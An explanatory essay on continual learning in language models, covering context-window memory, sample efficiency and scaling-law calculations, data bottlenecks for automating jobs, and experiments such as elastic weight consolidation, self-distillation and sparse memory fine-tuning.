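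Newer designs need less memory per token. The figure for Llama 3 would be eight times as large if its 64 attention heads didn't already share 8 sets of keys and values. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, stores a compressed list of 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 KB per token at two bytes per number. This would reduce the cache for the slower text record to about 0.19 terabytes, but the video would still need 70 terabytes. Patel also mentions sparse attention, in which the model reads only part of the cache for each new token, and methods that compact the cache.

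Another approach is to give the model a memory that stays the same size however much text it reads. Titans, a design from Google researchers, does this with a small network inside the model that updates its own weights as it reads. Titans therefore still relies on some learning in the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also notes that the largest version in the experiments had only 760 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama 3 70B.

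Patel also uses Llama 3 to compare the cache with what a model keeps from training. Llama 3's 70 billion weights have 16 bits each, or 1.12 trillion bits in total. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights have room for 1.12 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.075 bits per training token. The cache uses 327,680 bytes × 8 ≈ 2.6 million bits per token, about 35 million times as much.

This number compares storage space, not knowledge. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to record which one occurred. The rest of the 2.6 million bits are intermediate results that the model could recompute from the text. The 2 million words from six months of work take up only about 12 megabytes as plain text, which is why products save notes as text and rebuild the cache when they need it.

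Patel draws a different lesson from the gap, which is that learning requires compression. He thinks people get better at their jobs by keeping a few insights and forgetting most of each day. He mentions people who can recall random tables of numbers years later but have trouble with abstractions and metaphors. He also points out that a cache cannot keep growing as a model learns from more users. But good notes also compress experience, and they can be kept separate for each customer. It is still unclear whether a model can do as much with a page of insights as it could if training had put them into its weights.

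### Skills and very long contexts

Patel's saxophone analogy is about a skill that is hard to convey in words. Chess is a harder case for his argument, because text can record every move of a game. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* argued that models still cannot learn from their context to play like the best humans after a similar number of games, though they can learn the rules. The commenter did not expect larger models to change this. On this view, a model that searches its notes, much like one that searches the web, uses skills it already had.

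The proposal's author replied that Claude can play a newly invented game after reading the rules and some examples. It makes mistakes, but if it writes down what went wrong and why, the next copy should play better. The two claims are compatible, since notes could turn a beginner into a decent player without producing a champion. Neither of them measured how much a model would improve over a series of notes. Decent performance may often be enough to automate a job, since an office can use a merely competent bookkeeper, but the notes would have to bring the model up to that level.

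Another commenter compared a model's written notes to a person's habit of writing everything down. People tend not to memorise what they can look up, whereas experts know their field so well that they rarely need to look things up. The author answered that people may depend on long-term memory only because they can keep about ten things in mind at once. A model can keep a million tokens in its context window, and it reads around 100,000 words a second where a person reads ten. The commenter, who works with language models every day, was not convinced, because the models' attention is generally worse than a person's in many ways, and a large context window is of little use if the model overlooks what is in it.

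Patel raised the same problem with Amodei. He said that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed in roughly the same range for two years, and that users reported models were worse at taking everything into account in much longer contexts. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He said that quality may suffer if a company trains a model on short contexts but lets customers use longer ones, and that the solution is to train on longer contexts and find ways to store the larger cache.

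In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel drew a pessimistic conclusion from this answer. If training on short contexts does not prepare a model for long ones, he asked, why should training on office tasks prepare it to build a business from scratch? He admitted he might be reading too much into the remark. The conclusion does not follow directly, because a model that fails on texts longer than any it has trained on can still apply what it learned to new subjects. But Amodei's solution has a drawback that Patel raised in the interview and neither of them pursued. Longer training examples use more computing power, so a developer can train on fewer of them. Records of a person's first six months in a job are also much harder to find than short texts.

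### Whether a frozen model can imitate learning

Byrnes's objection would apply even if context windows were unlimited and models used them perfectly. His example is a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error, changing its weights over a million rounds. If a developer trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the program's moves and then froze the transformer's weights, the transformer might copy the program's play at a given stage very well. The original program would get better with more practice, but Byrnes argues that the frozen copy would not go on to play better than anything it had seen in training.

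The program improves because each change to its weights builds on earlier ones. To imitate this, the transformer would have to reproduce millions of these changes in its intermediate results while its own weights stayed the same. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could discover the program's learning rule and run it, but a real transformer can only come as close as its fixed structure allows. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, which might be enough for what people learn in a minute but not for what they learn in years.

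Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. A developer removes linear algebra, and everything that builds on it, from a model's training data, then gives the trained model a linear algebra textbook in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the book. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it has to produce the next token. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and Byrnes thinks it would run out of layers. A student needs weeks to learn the subject, but each idea she learns changes her brain and makes the next page easier to understand.

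A critic replied in the comments that a model could write itself an explanation of matrices and read it back, instead of doing everything in one pass. The KV cache would then contain an understanding that later steps could use, much as updated weights would. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that turn out to help. Byrnes answered that the model's notes are just more text, which it must interpret each time with the same unchanged weights. The critic agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, which nobody has run, but thought further scaling could plausibly change this.

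Even if Byrnes is right, most jobs don't require anyone to build up a new branch of mathematics. A new accountant has to learn the firm's suppliers, software and habits, and a model already has the concepts it needs to understand a note about them. Byrnes thinks that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new. He expects models to do badly when the work involves many unfamiliar, connected ideas, such as work on a company's large and unusual private codebase. This conflicts with Amodei's impression that Claude Code can work well by reading the code.

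## Sample efficiency and the supply of training data

Byrnes and Amodei disagree about how much a model can learn while its weights stay fixed, whereas Patel addresses learning that changes the weights. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), he argued that models need so many examples during training that AI companies have to supply huge amounts of data for every skill. If he is right, models lack continual learning partly because they learn too little from each example. A week in an office teaches a person a lot, but it does not contain enough data to train a model.

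### How large the gap is

Patel assumes that a child hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, this comes to 210 million words by age 18, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, without giving a source, and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

| Training data | Multiple of 200 million tokens |
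|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) | 75,000 |
| 100 trillion tokens | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 |

A million-fold difference therefore requires 200 trillion tokens, which is near the top of Patel's range. At the bottom of the range, the difference is still 50,000-fold.

These figures compare a whole childhood with a whole training run, so they don't measure how much data a trained model needs to learn one more skill. On that question, Patel again cites the experts whom AI companies pay for training data. Job listings for this work include ones for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, a model attempts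 each task hundreds or thousands of times.

The spending shows that AI companies find this data worth buying, but not the minimum they need. They may be paying for the last few percentage points of reliability. Patel's comparison with driving has a similar weakness. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel says that even counting 16 years of earlier experience, this is three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. But the companies want cars that drive much more safely than a teenager with 20 hours of practice.

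Patel also thinks data explains why open models lag only about four months behind the best closed ones, a figure he takes from the research group Epoch. Competitors can collect a model's answers and train on them, but those answers don't reveal the developer's training tricks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he had suggested other reasons for the close competition, such as labs hiring each other's staff, so the short lag is weak evidence that data is the cause.

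### Why larger models would not close the gap

Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel argues that even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. Patel is responding to the argument that a model 20 times as large as today's leading models might learn as efficiently as a person. That argument assumes that a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters.

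His reply relies on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting new text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited training data.

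Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. To find the best size, we substitute D = C/(6N) and set the derivative of L with respect to N to zero. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows in full, the two terms then balance:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited parameters, the size term disappears. We can then reduce the data to a smaller amount D′, until the data term alone is as large as both terms were before:

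B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

For the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Using 20 times as many parameters, as in the comparison with the brain, would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 4.5.

The result hardly depends on which published estimates of the exponents we use. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points and found that the published formula fitted them badly, partly because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) uses 0.353 for both exponents, which gives the same factor. If the two exponents were equal, they would have to be about 0.06 for the factor to reach 100,000.

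Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the corrected formula, a model with unlimited parameters would need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's error. That is still over 900 times as many tokens as Patel's child hears and reads.

The factor of 8.5 applies only if the developer originally divided the budget optimally between parameters and data. Many developers instead train smaller models on more data, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, while about 20 is optimal under the corrected formula. For a model like this, unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed about 33-fold, which would still leave over 2,000 childhoods' worth of text.

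The formula also assumes that the size and data terms stay independent at any model size, which nobody can test for an infinite model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further it extrapolates from small training runs to large ones. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits badly when a model has very little data for its size. Five such runs had unusually high errors, so a huge model with little data might do even worse than the formula predicts.

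Finally, the formula describes only one way of training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limited the data to 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a childhood, but allowed unlimited computing power. It repeated the data, used stronger regularisation (which discourages a model from memorising its examples), enlarged the models and combined several of them. The paper estimates that this could match its ordinary method with 5.17 times less data. For further training on mathematical text, its methods were 17.5 times as data-efficient as the usual approach. These gains are real but small compared with a 50,000-fold gap. Patel's calculation is good evidence that size alone will not close the gap, but it cannot rule out a better way of learning.

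### Evolution, the senses and learning in context

Evolution might count as a person's pretraining, since a newborn, unlike a model, does not start from random weights. Patel answers that the genome is too small to store the results of such training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas a leading model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution instead found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens during life.

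This answer is convincing about stored knowledge, but it leaves open the possibility that evolution supplied an excellent learning procedure. If it did, AI researchers have to find a comparable one, which more text will not provide. Patel adds that evolution cannot explain why models need so much data for each additional skill after pretraining, when an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

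Patel estimates that also counting what children see, hear and touch would raise the total for a childhood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model with 10 trillion training tokens would have had only a hundred times as much data. But Patel argues that most of this sensory information cannot be what makes people smart, because people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This is a good argument that no single sense is essential, but a weaker one that children don't need some rich experience of the world, because a blind child still hears and touches things.

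Another objection is that childhood is the wrong comparison, because employers hire adults and companies use models that have already been trained. The relevant measure at work is how quickly a model learns within a session, where a few examples may be enough, as Patel found when he rewrote a paragraph of his essay. In his next essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he accepts that models are sample-efficient in this sense and have been improving. His remaining concern is how models can retain what they learn, because he says training it into the weights gives up the efficiency of learning in context.

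Poor sample efficiency therefore doesn't fully explain the lack of continual learning. Models can learn quickly within a session, and they can retain what they learn in training, but Patel wants an employee who learns quickly and retains what they learn. If training needed as few examples as in-context learning does, much of the problem would disappear, although the new training might still damage old abilities. Poor sample efficiency in training would also matter much less if written notes preserved everything useful from a session.

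### What human-level efficiency would mean

Greenblatt argued in a comment on Patel's first essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that an AI as sample-efficient as the best people would do far more than fill office jobs. He estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, or about 3 × 10^14 a second for 30 years. He expected AI companies to carry out training runs of 10^27 operations soon, or about 3,300 lifetimes. If a system learned as efficiently as a person and used no more computing power, such a run should produce a vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. Greenblatt concluded that AI would either remain less sample-efficient than people or need more computing power for each example.

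Training Chinchilla took about 5.76 × 10^23 operations, roughly what a human brain performs in two lifetimes by Greenblatt's estimate, but it used 7,000 times as much text as Patel's child encounters. A lack of computing power therefore does not explain why the model needed so much more text, unless the brain does far more computation than Greenblatt assumes. That is possible, because his estimate is rough.

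A system that needed 3,300 lifetimes of experience would also need a source for it. More computing power lets a system study its data more thoroughly, but it does not increase the number of cases a small-town lawyer handles. The argument is more convincing as a reason not to treat human efficiency as the standard for automating jobs. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job. He thinks companies can make up for poor efficiency with many training environments, extra computing power when feedback is scarce, and skills that they teach once and copy to every user.

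### Tasks that a model can repeat

Training environments work best for tasks that a model can attempt many times. Suppose a model solves a programming task in 1 attempt out of 100. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of the code, run the tests on each result and expect about ten successes to train on. With only one attempt, the developer would have a 99% chance of getting no successes.

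Patel calls a task "grindable" if a model can practise it through many parallel attempts from the same starting point. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs an automatic check of the result, but he argues that such a check is not enough to make a task grindable. Checking whether an agent has ordered the right item from Amazon is easy, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its website. Developers have to build copies of websites and applications instead, which takes a lot of work. Patel expects this to become much easier once AI can write accurate copies itself.

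Other work is harder to reproduce for training. A founder cannot start the same company a thousand times, and a lawyer cannot repeat a trial with a different closing argument. The result may take years, and even then it is hard to tell which decision caused it. Patel gives elections and profitable trading as further examples. A model that has to learn this kind of work from experience must learn a lot from a few attempts, unless skills it has practised elsewhere carry over or it can build its own simulation to practise in.

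Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even excellent sample efficiency would not be enough, because for most tasks the relevant data do not exist. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiation but very few complete records of what negotiators did and how it turned out. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code is itself the product. He adds that simulations cannot supply the missing data if success depends on the preferences of customers or voters, who reveal them only when someone makes them a real offer.

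This is a strong argument against expecting an AI to learn every profession inside a data centre. It is a weaker argument against automating jobs gradually, since firms can put AI to work and record what happens, which is how Reed himself expects progress to come. But if the data appear only one customer or one court case at a time, sample efficiency matters more, because the model has to learn as much as possible from each one.

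### Forethought's reply

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), by the research organisation Forethought, answers many of these worries. Forethought is mainly concerned with a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without a matching increase in computing power. It accepts that today's methods would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which would take years or decades to collect. But it expects automated researchers to invent a much more efficient learning algorithm first. AI could then learn a job from as little data as a person needs.

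Such an algorithm might work on digital exercises and fail in a real office. Forethought replies that learning algorithms carry over to new tasks much better than the networks they produce. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can learn both games. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound. These examples show that some algorithms are very general, but chess and Go have exact rules and allow unlimited practice, so AlphaZero provides little evidence about learning from a few ambiguous cases.

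Reed doubts that automated researchers could even tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems. Forethought suggests developing an algorithm on one group of digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software, and on a few tasks outside the data centre. AI companies could already begin to use this sensible test. A good result would be much stronger evidence than the analogy with AlphaZero.

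Another worry is that AI has improved by using more and more data, which cannot continue. Forethought answers that software progress means getting the same abilities from less computing power and less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. But it admits that much of the measured progress may come from better data, and that it is unclear how much more sample-efficient training has become. Reed objects on the same grounds that if experts' work produced much of the past improvement, we cannot assume that better algorithms alone would continue the trend.

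Expert data also becomes less useful as AI approaches the experts' level. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples, but nobody can demonstrate work beyond human ability. Forethought expects AI to produce better examples by thinking for longer, and to practise on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. It thinks progress would be slower but would still accelerate. For instance, two successive steps that would have taken four months and then one month might take six months and then six weeks. Most jobs require only human-level work, so the limits of expert data matter less for automating them.

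The last of Forethought's bottlenecks is closer to Patel's problem. Today's models understand the transformer because millions of articles, tutorials and programs explain or use it. If AI researchers invented a replacement, only a few papers would cover it, and models might be worse at using the new technique than the old one. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and thinks AI could overcome it by writing many examples or by learning more efficiently. A firm's unusual way of closing its accounts is similarly undocumented. A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought there was a good chance that an intelligence explosion could not begin until AI had roughly human sample efficiency, because researchers need judgement that keeps up with a changing field.

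Forethought expects AI to get the data for most jobs quickly once it learns efficiently. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. For skills specific to one role, AI would have to follow the employee who does the job, which takes longer. Companies might also refuse to hand over data that gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay these companies a lot for their data, or train a separate AI for each that only it can use. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

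People who already collect such data are more cautious. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments, says there are few good experts to hire and that working too quickly produces "slop". He thinks recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current methods. His company sells an alternative to such recordings, but his point is consistent with Forethought's premise that messy data will be enough only after a large improvement in learning.

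Forethought's case therefore depends on AI research being automated first, which has not happened yet. Forethought accepts that data shortages might significantly delay that automation. It gives reasons to expect that poor sample efficiency will not last, but does not dispute that models are inefficient now.

### Many copies and rare tasks

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that AI can learn jobs quickly even if each model still learns inefficiently. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he proposes that many copies collect data together. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person but 20,000 copies gather it, they get enough in a twentieth of the time one person would take.

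This depends on how often the task occurs and whether copies of the model may share their data. Suppose a person learns an accounting task from 10 examples and a model needs 10,000.

| Invented task | Examples per month | Time to collect 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Entering an invoice in a popular program | 10 million | 43 minutes |
| Closing the monthly accounts in a way common to 5,000 firms | 5,000 | 2 months |
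| Closing them in one firm's own way | 1 | 833 years |

For the first task, poor sample efficiency hardly matters. Patel agrees that AI companies can train very wastefully and still make money, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. The second task is manageable as long as the firms pool their data. If each firm insists on an AI trained only on its own records, as Forethought suggests, they are all in the same position as the firm in the last row.

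More copies do not help that firm. A model could learn the procedure from a written explanation or from ten examples in its context window, if it kept what it learned. Otherwise, the firm needs a training method that needs far fewer examples. The share of such tasks varies from job to job, and Patel himself writes that this is more a question about jobs than about AI research.

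## Experiments on updating a model's weights after release

A firm that wants to teach a model its own way of closing accounts needs a training method that works with very few examples and does not damage the model's other abilities. Researchers have worked on preventing this damage for much longer than on training with very few examples.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Because tasks share weights, training a network on task B can damage what it learned for task A. Mixing old examples into the new training data prevents this. However, the store of old examples then grows with every task, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, considered impractical for large numbers of tasks. They reasoned that a large network can solve task B with many different combinations of weights, so one of them probably lies close to the solution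 for task A. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, looks for it by adding a penalty to the error:

L = L_B + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of a weight, and θᵢ* is its value after task A. Fᵢ estimates how much the results on task A depend on that weight, and λ sets how important the old task is. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if its Fᵢ is 100, but only 0.00005 if its Fᵢ is 0.01. Training therefore mostly changes weights that have little effect on task A.

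The researchers first trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different way for each task. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell as soon as training on the second began. A penalty that protected all weights equally left too little freedom to learn the second task, but with elastic weight consolidation the network learned a series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. The researchers then trained a program on ten Atari games in turn. It could earn at most one point per game, for playing at human level. With ordinary training its total never reached one point, but with elastic weight consolidation it learned several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit results and found that protecting the weights slightly slows new learning.

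In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), Lampinen argues that this line of research focused on the wrong problems. It mostly studied small networks that learned many tasks from scratch, but weight changes for different tasks interfere less in wider networks. Forgetting can also look worse than it is. Several studies found that after a network's answers on an old task got worse, its inner layers still contained information about the task, so retraining the output layers restored much of the ability.

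Lampinen considers poor sample efficiency a more important problem than forgetting, and adds that there is no general recipe for carrying what a model learns in context beyond that context. Pretrained language models still forget a lot in experiments, though how much depends heavily on the training method.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5, an open 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while scores on the unrelated tasks hardly changed. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning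 reached similar results on the new task only when they also lost old abilities, and the loss was greatest when the new task was mathematics.

Their explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero if they are identical. Models forgot more when training caused a larger KL divergence between their original and new answers on the new task. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers to which it already assigns a fairly high probability, so it tends to find a solution close to where it started. Supervised examples may lead it to a more distant solution that is no better.

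In a small experiment, a network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. Reinforcement learning let the network keep its preferred even digit, whereas supervised training imposed an arbitrary one. The KL divergence, which measures how far the network's answers moved, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models. When the researchers chose the supervised answers to keep the divergence as small as possible, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the answers move, and reinforcement learning is one way to keep them close.

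Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed very few weights, but they traced this to a number format that rounded small changes away. With a more precise format, nearly all the weights changed and performance was the same. This contradicts part of Patel's explanation. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that reinforcement learning avoids overwriting what the model knows because it changes very few weights.

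Each model in these experiments learned only one new task, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds for the largest models. Reinforcement learning also needs a score for every attempt, and office work often doesn't provide one.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the session

On-policy self-distillation is an attempt to get the same protection without a score. Suppose the assistant has worked with the accounts clerk for a day, and its context window contains everything the clerk explained. A developer now wants the model to work as well without this context:

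1. The student, which is the model without the day's context, receives a task and writes an answer.
2. The teacher is the same model with the context. It reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
3. At every token, the training program calculates the divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.
4. The program changes the student's weights to reduce the total.

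Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, write the loss as

L = Σₜ D(π_T(· | x, c, y₍<t₎), π_S(· | x, y₍<t₎))

Here x is the task, c is the context given only to the teacher, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the student's answer before token t. π_T and π_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, and D is the divergence between them.

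Suppose the student has written "Book this fare under" and gives "travel" a probability of 80% and "project costs" 20%. The teacher, which has access to the correction, gives them 5% and 95%. If we treat each as a single token, the KL divergence from the student to the teacher is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.95) ≈ 1.9. Where the student copies the supplier's name from the invoice, both models give almost all the probability to the same next token, so the divergence is close to zero. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens where the day's experience changes the prediction.

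The method needs no external reward because the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning often gives only one score for a whole attempt. Patel adds that the method makes more sense than training a model to reproduce the session's transcript word for word. But if the clerk made a mistake, or the model misunderstood a correction, the teacher would have learned the wrong thing and training would make the error permanent.

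*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, by researchers at MIT and ETH Zurich, tested a version in which the teacher receives an expert's example answer for each task instead of a session. Most experiments used a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The model chose the right software tool in 42% of cases without the example and in 100% with it. The teacher's answers also diverged less from the original model's (0.68) than those of a model trained with supervision did (1.26).

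The researchers then trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with supervised training, each skill deteriorated once training on the next began. Self-distillation also preserved general abilities much better, although the paper reports some loss.

Another test used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen in pretraining. The indirect questions required the model to apply the new facts, such as by identifying which countries had needed humanitarian aid.

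| Method | Fully correct answers | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0% | 0% |
| Continued training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation did almost as well as looking up the article. The last row shows the best that retrieval could do, since in practice a search would sometimes miss the right article. Still, for isolated facts, good retrieval seems to be as useful as updating the weights.

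Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from its context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised training with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four percentage points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion, which is encouraging for larger models. But the three skills came with prepared datasets and expert answers, and learning from ordinary conversations with users was left for future work. Six months in an office would involve far more skills, many overlapping, and some of the lessons would be wrong.

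### Where self-distillation fails

Problems arise when the teacher has information the student cannot infer. Kaur and colleagues trained five models of up to 8 billion parameters that reason at length before answering. The teacher had the full solution to each mathematics problem. All five models did worse afterwards on three mathematics competitions. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while the least affected model's score fell by less than one percentage point.

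A teacher that has already seen the solution has little reason to write "wait" or "maybe" and reconsider. Training therefore discourages these words in the student, which still needs to check its work because it does not have the solution. The trained models wrote shorter answers and corrected themselves less. They did as well as before or better when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and did worse mainly when allowed more. Training did less harm when the teacher saw only the final answer. A larger teacher raised the smallest model's score to 39.2% when it did not have the solution, but lowered the score to 35.0% when it did.

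By contrast, a reasoning model in the MIT experiments improved from 31.2% to 43.7% on medical questions. The two results are compatible because that model trained on the kind of question it was tested on, and its teacher saw examples without written-out reasoning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, also concludes that the harm comes from the kind of hidden information rather than self-distillation itself. But no choice of hidden information has worked for every model. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) varied what the teacher saw, from full solutions to examples from unrelated problems, and one of its models got worse in every condition.

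*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why the student cannot always match the teacher. If the teacher's answer depends on information the student lacks, then with one common form of the loss the student can at best learn the average of the teacher's answers over all the contexts. Suppose a developer trains one model on sessions from two firms. One firm books train fares under travel and the other under project costs. If nothing in the task identifies the firm, the student will learn to give each account a probability of 50%, which is useless to both firms.

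Improved accuracy also does not prove that the hidden information reached the weights. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the largest gains when a teacher that reasoned at length trained a student that answered directly. Teachers without the solution often did as well as teachers with it, so the students had mostly benefited from the longer reasoning. This is a serious problem for claims about mathematics, but less so for the disaster articles, since the model could answer none of those questions before training.

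Another weakness, according to Patel, is that once the student makes a mistake, it continues along a path the teacher would not have taken, so feedback on the rest of the answer is of little use. One proposed remedy is for the teacher to rewrite the answer from the error onwards.

### Changing fewer weights, or changing them at different speeds

Sparse memory fine-tuning limits damage to what a model already knows by changing only a tiny part of the network. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one block of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, each containing trainable numbers. Each token uses only a few slots. To learn a new fact, the method changes slots that the fact uses heavily but ordinary text rarely uses. It scores each slot by multiplying the slot's share of current memory use by ln(1001/(n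 + 1)), where n is the number of samples, out of 1,000 samples of ordinary text, that use the slot. If all 1,000 use it, its score is zero and it stays unchanged. In the main experiment, the method changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, using paraphrases of each fact, and then measured how much its score fell on a separate set of general questions. The score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights and by 71% when they trained a LoRA, the small set of added weights that Mowshowitz suggested to Patel. With sparse memory fine-tuning, the score fell by only 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts.

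Of these experiments, this one is closest to a job in number of updates, since 1,000 facts in six months would be eight per working day. But each fact was true, clearly worded and independent of the others. Lin and colleagues write that retrieval is the natural solution for such facts today, and they hope to extend their method to skills such as programming, where it is harder to know what to look up. The original method also requires a model with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds these layers to already pretrained models and again reports little forgetting, but it too mainly tests factual questions.

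*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, introduces a model called Hope. In a transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the weights stay fixed after training. Hope adds blocks of weights that update at several speeds between these two extremes. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, and the slow ones keep it for longer. Hope also includes a version of Titans, an earlier Google design that updates a small network as it reads.

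To test the idea on existing models, the researchers converted Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models learned to sort texts into new categories, such as 77 kinds of banking query, better than models using the other methods tested, including elastic weight consolidation. In another experiment, models had to learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model, which relied on its context alone, lost most of what it had learned. A converted model with three additional levels of memory did almost as well as the ordinary model had when it learned each language separately.

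This is good evidence that several update speeds reduce forgetting, but two languages are a very short sequence compared with months of work. The full Hope design, which does not use standard attention, is also weak at remembering exact details. In a test of finding the right item among several in a 16,000-token text, a small Hope model scored 14.8%, a comparable transformer scored 61.4%, and a Hope variant that kept attention scored 60.8%. An accounts assistant would probably need that variant because it has to get invoice numbers exactly right.

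### Practice in simulations

Patel describes a more speculative idea he calls "dreaming", which, unlike these methods, would create new experience. A model would build simulations of its work, practise in them and update its weights. His example is EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person who had also played for two hours, because it plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one. A language model could likewise turn a few real cases into thousands of practice cases for a particular user.

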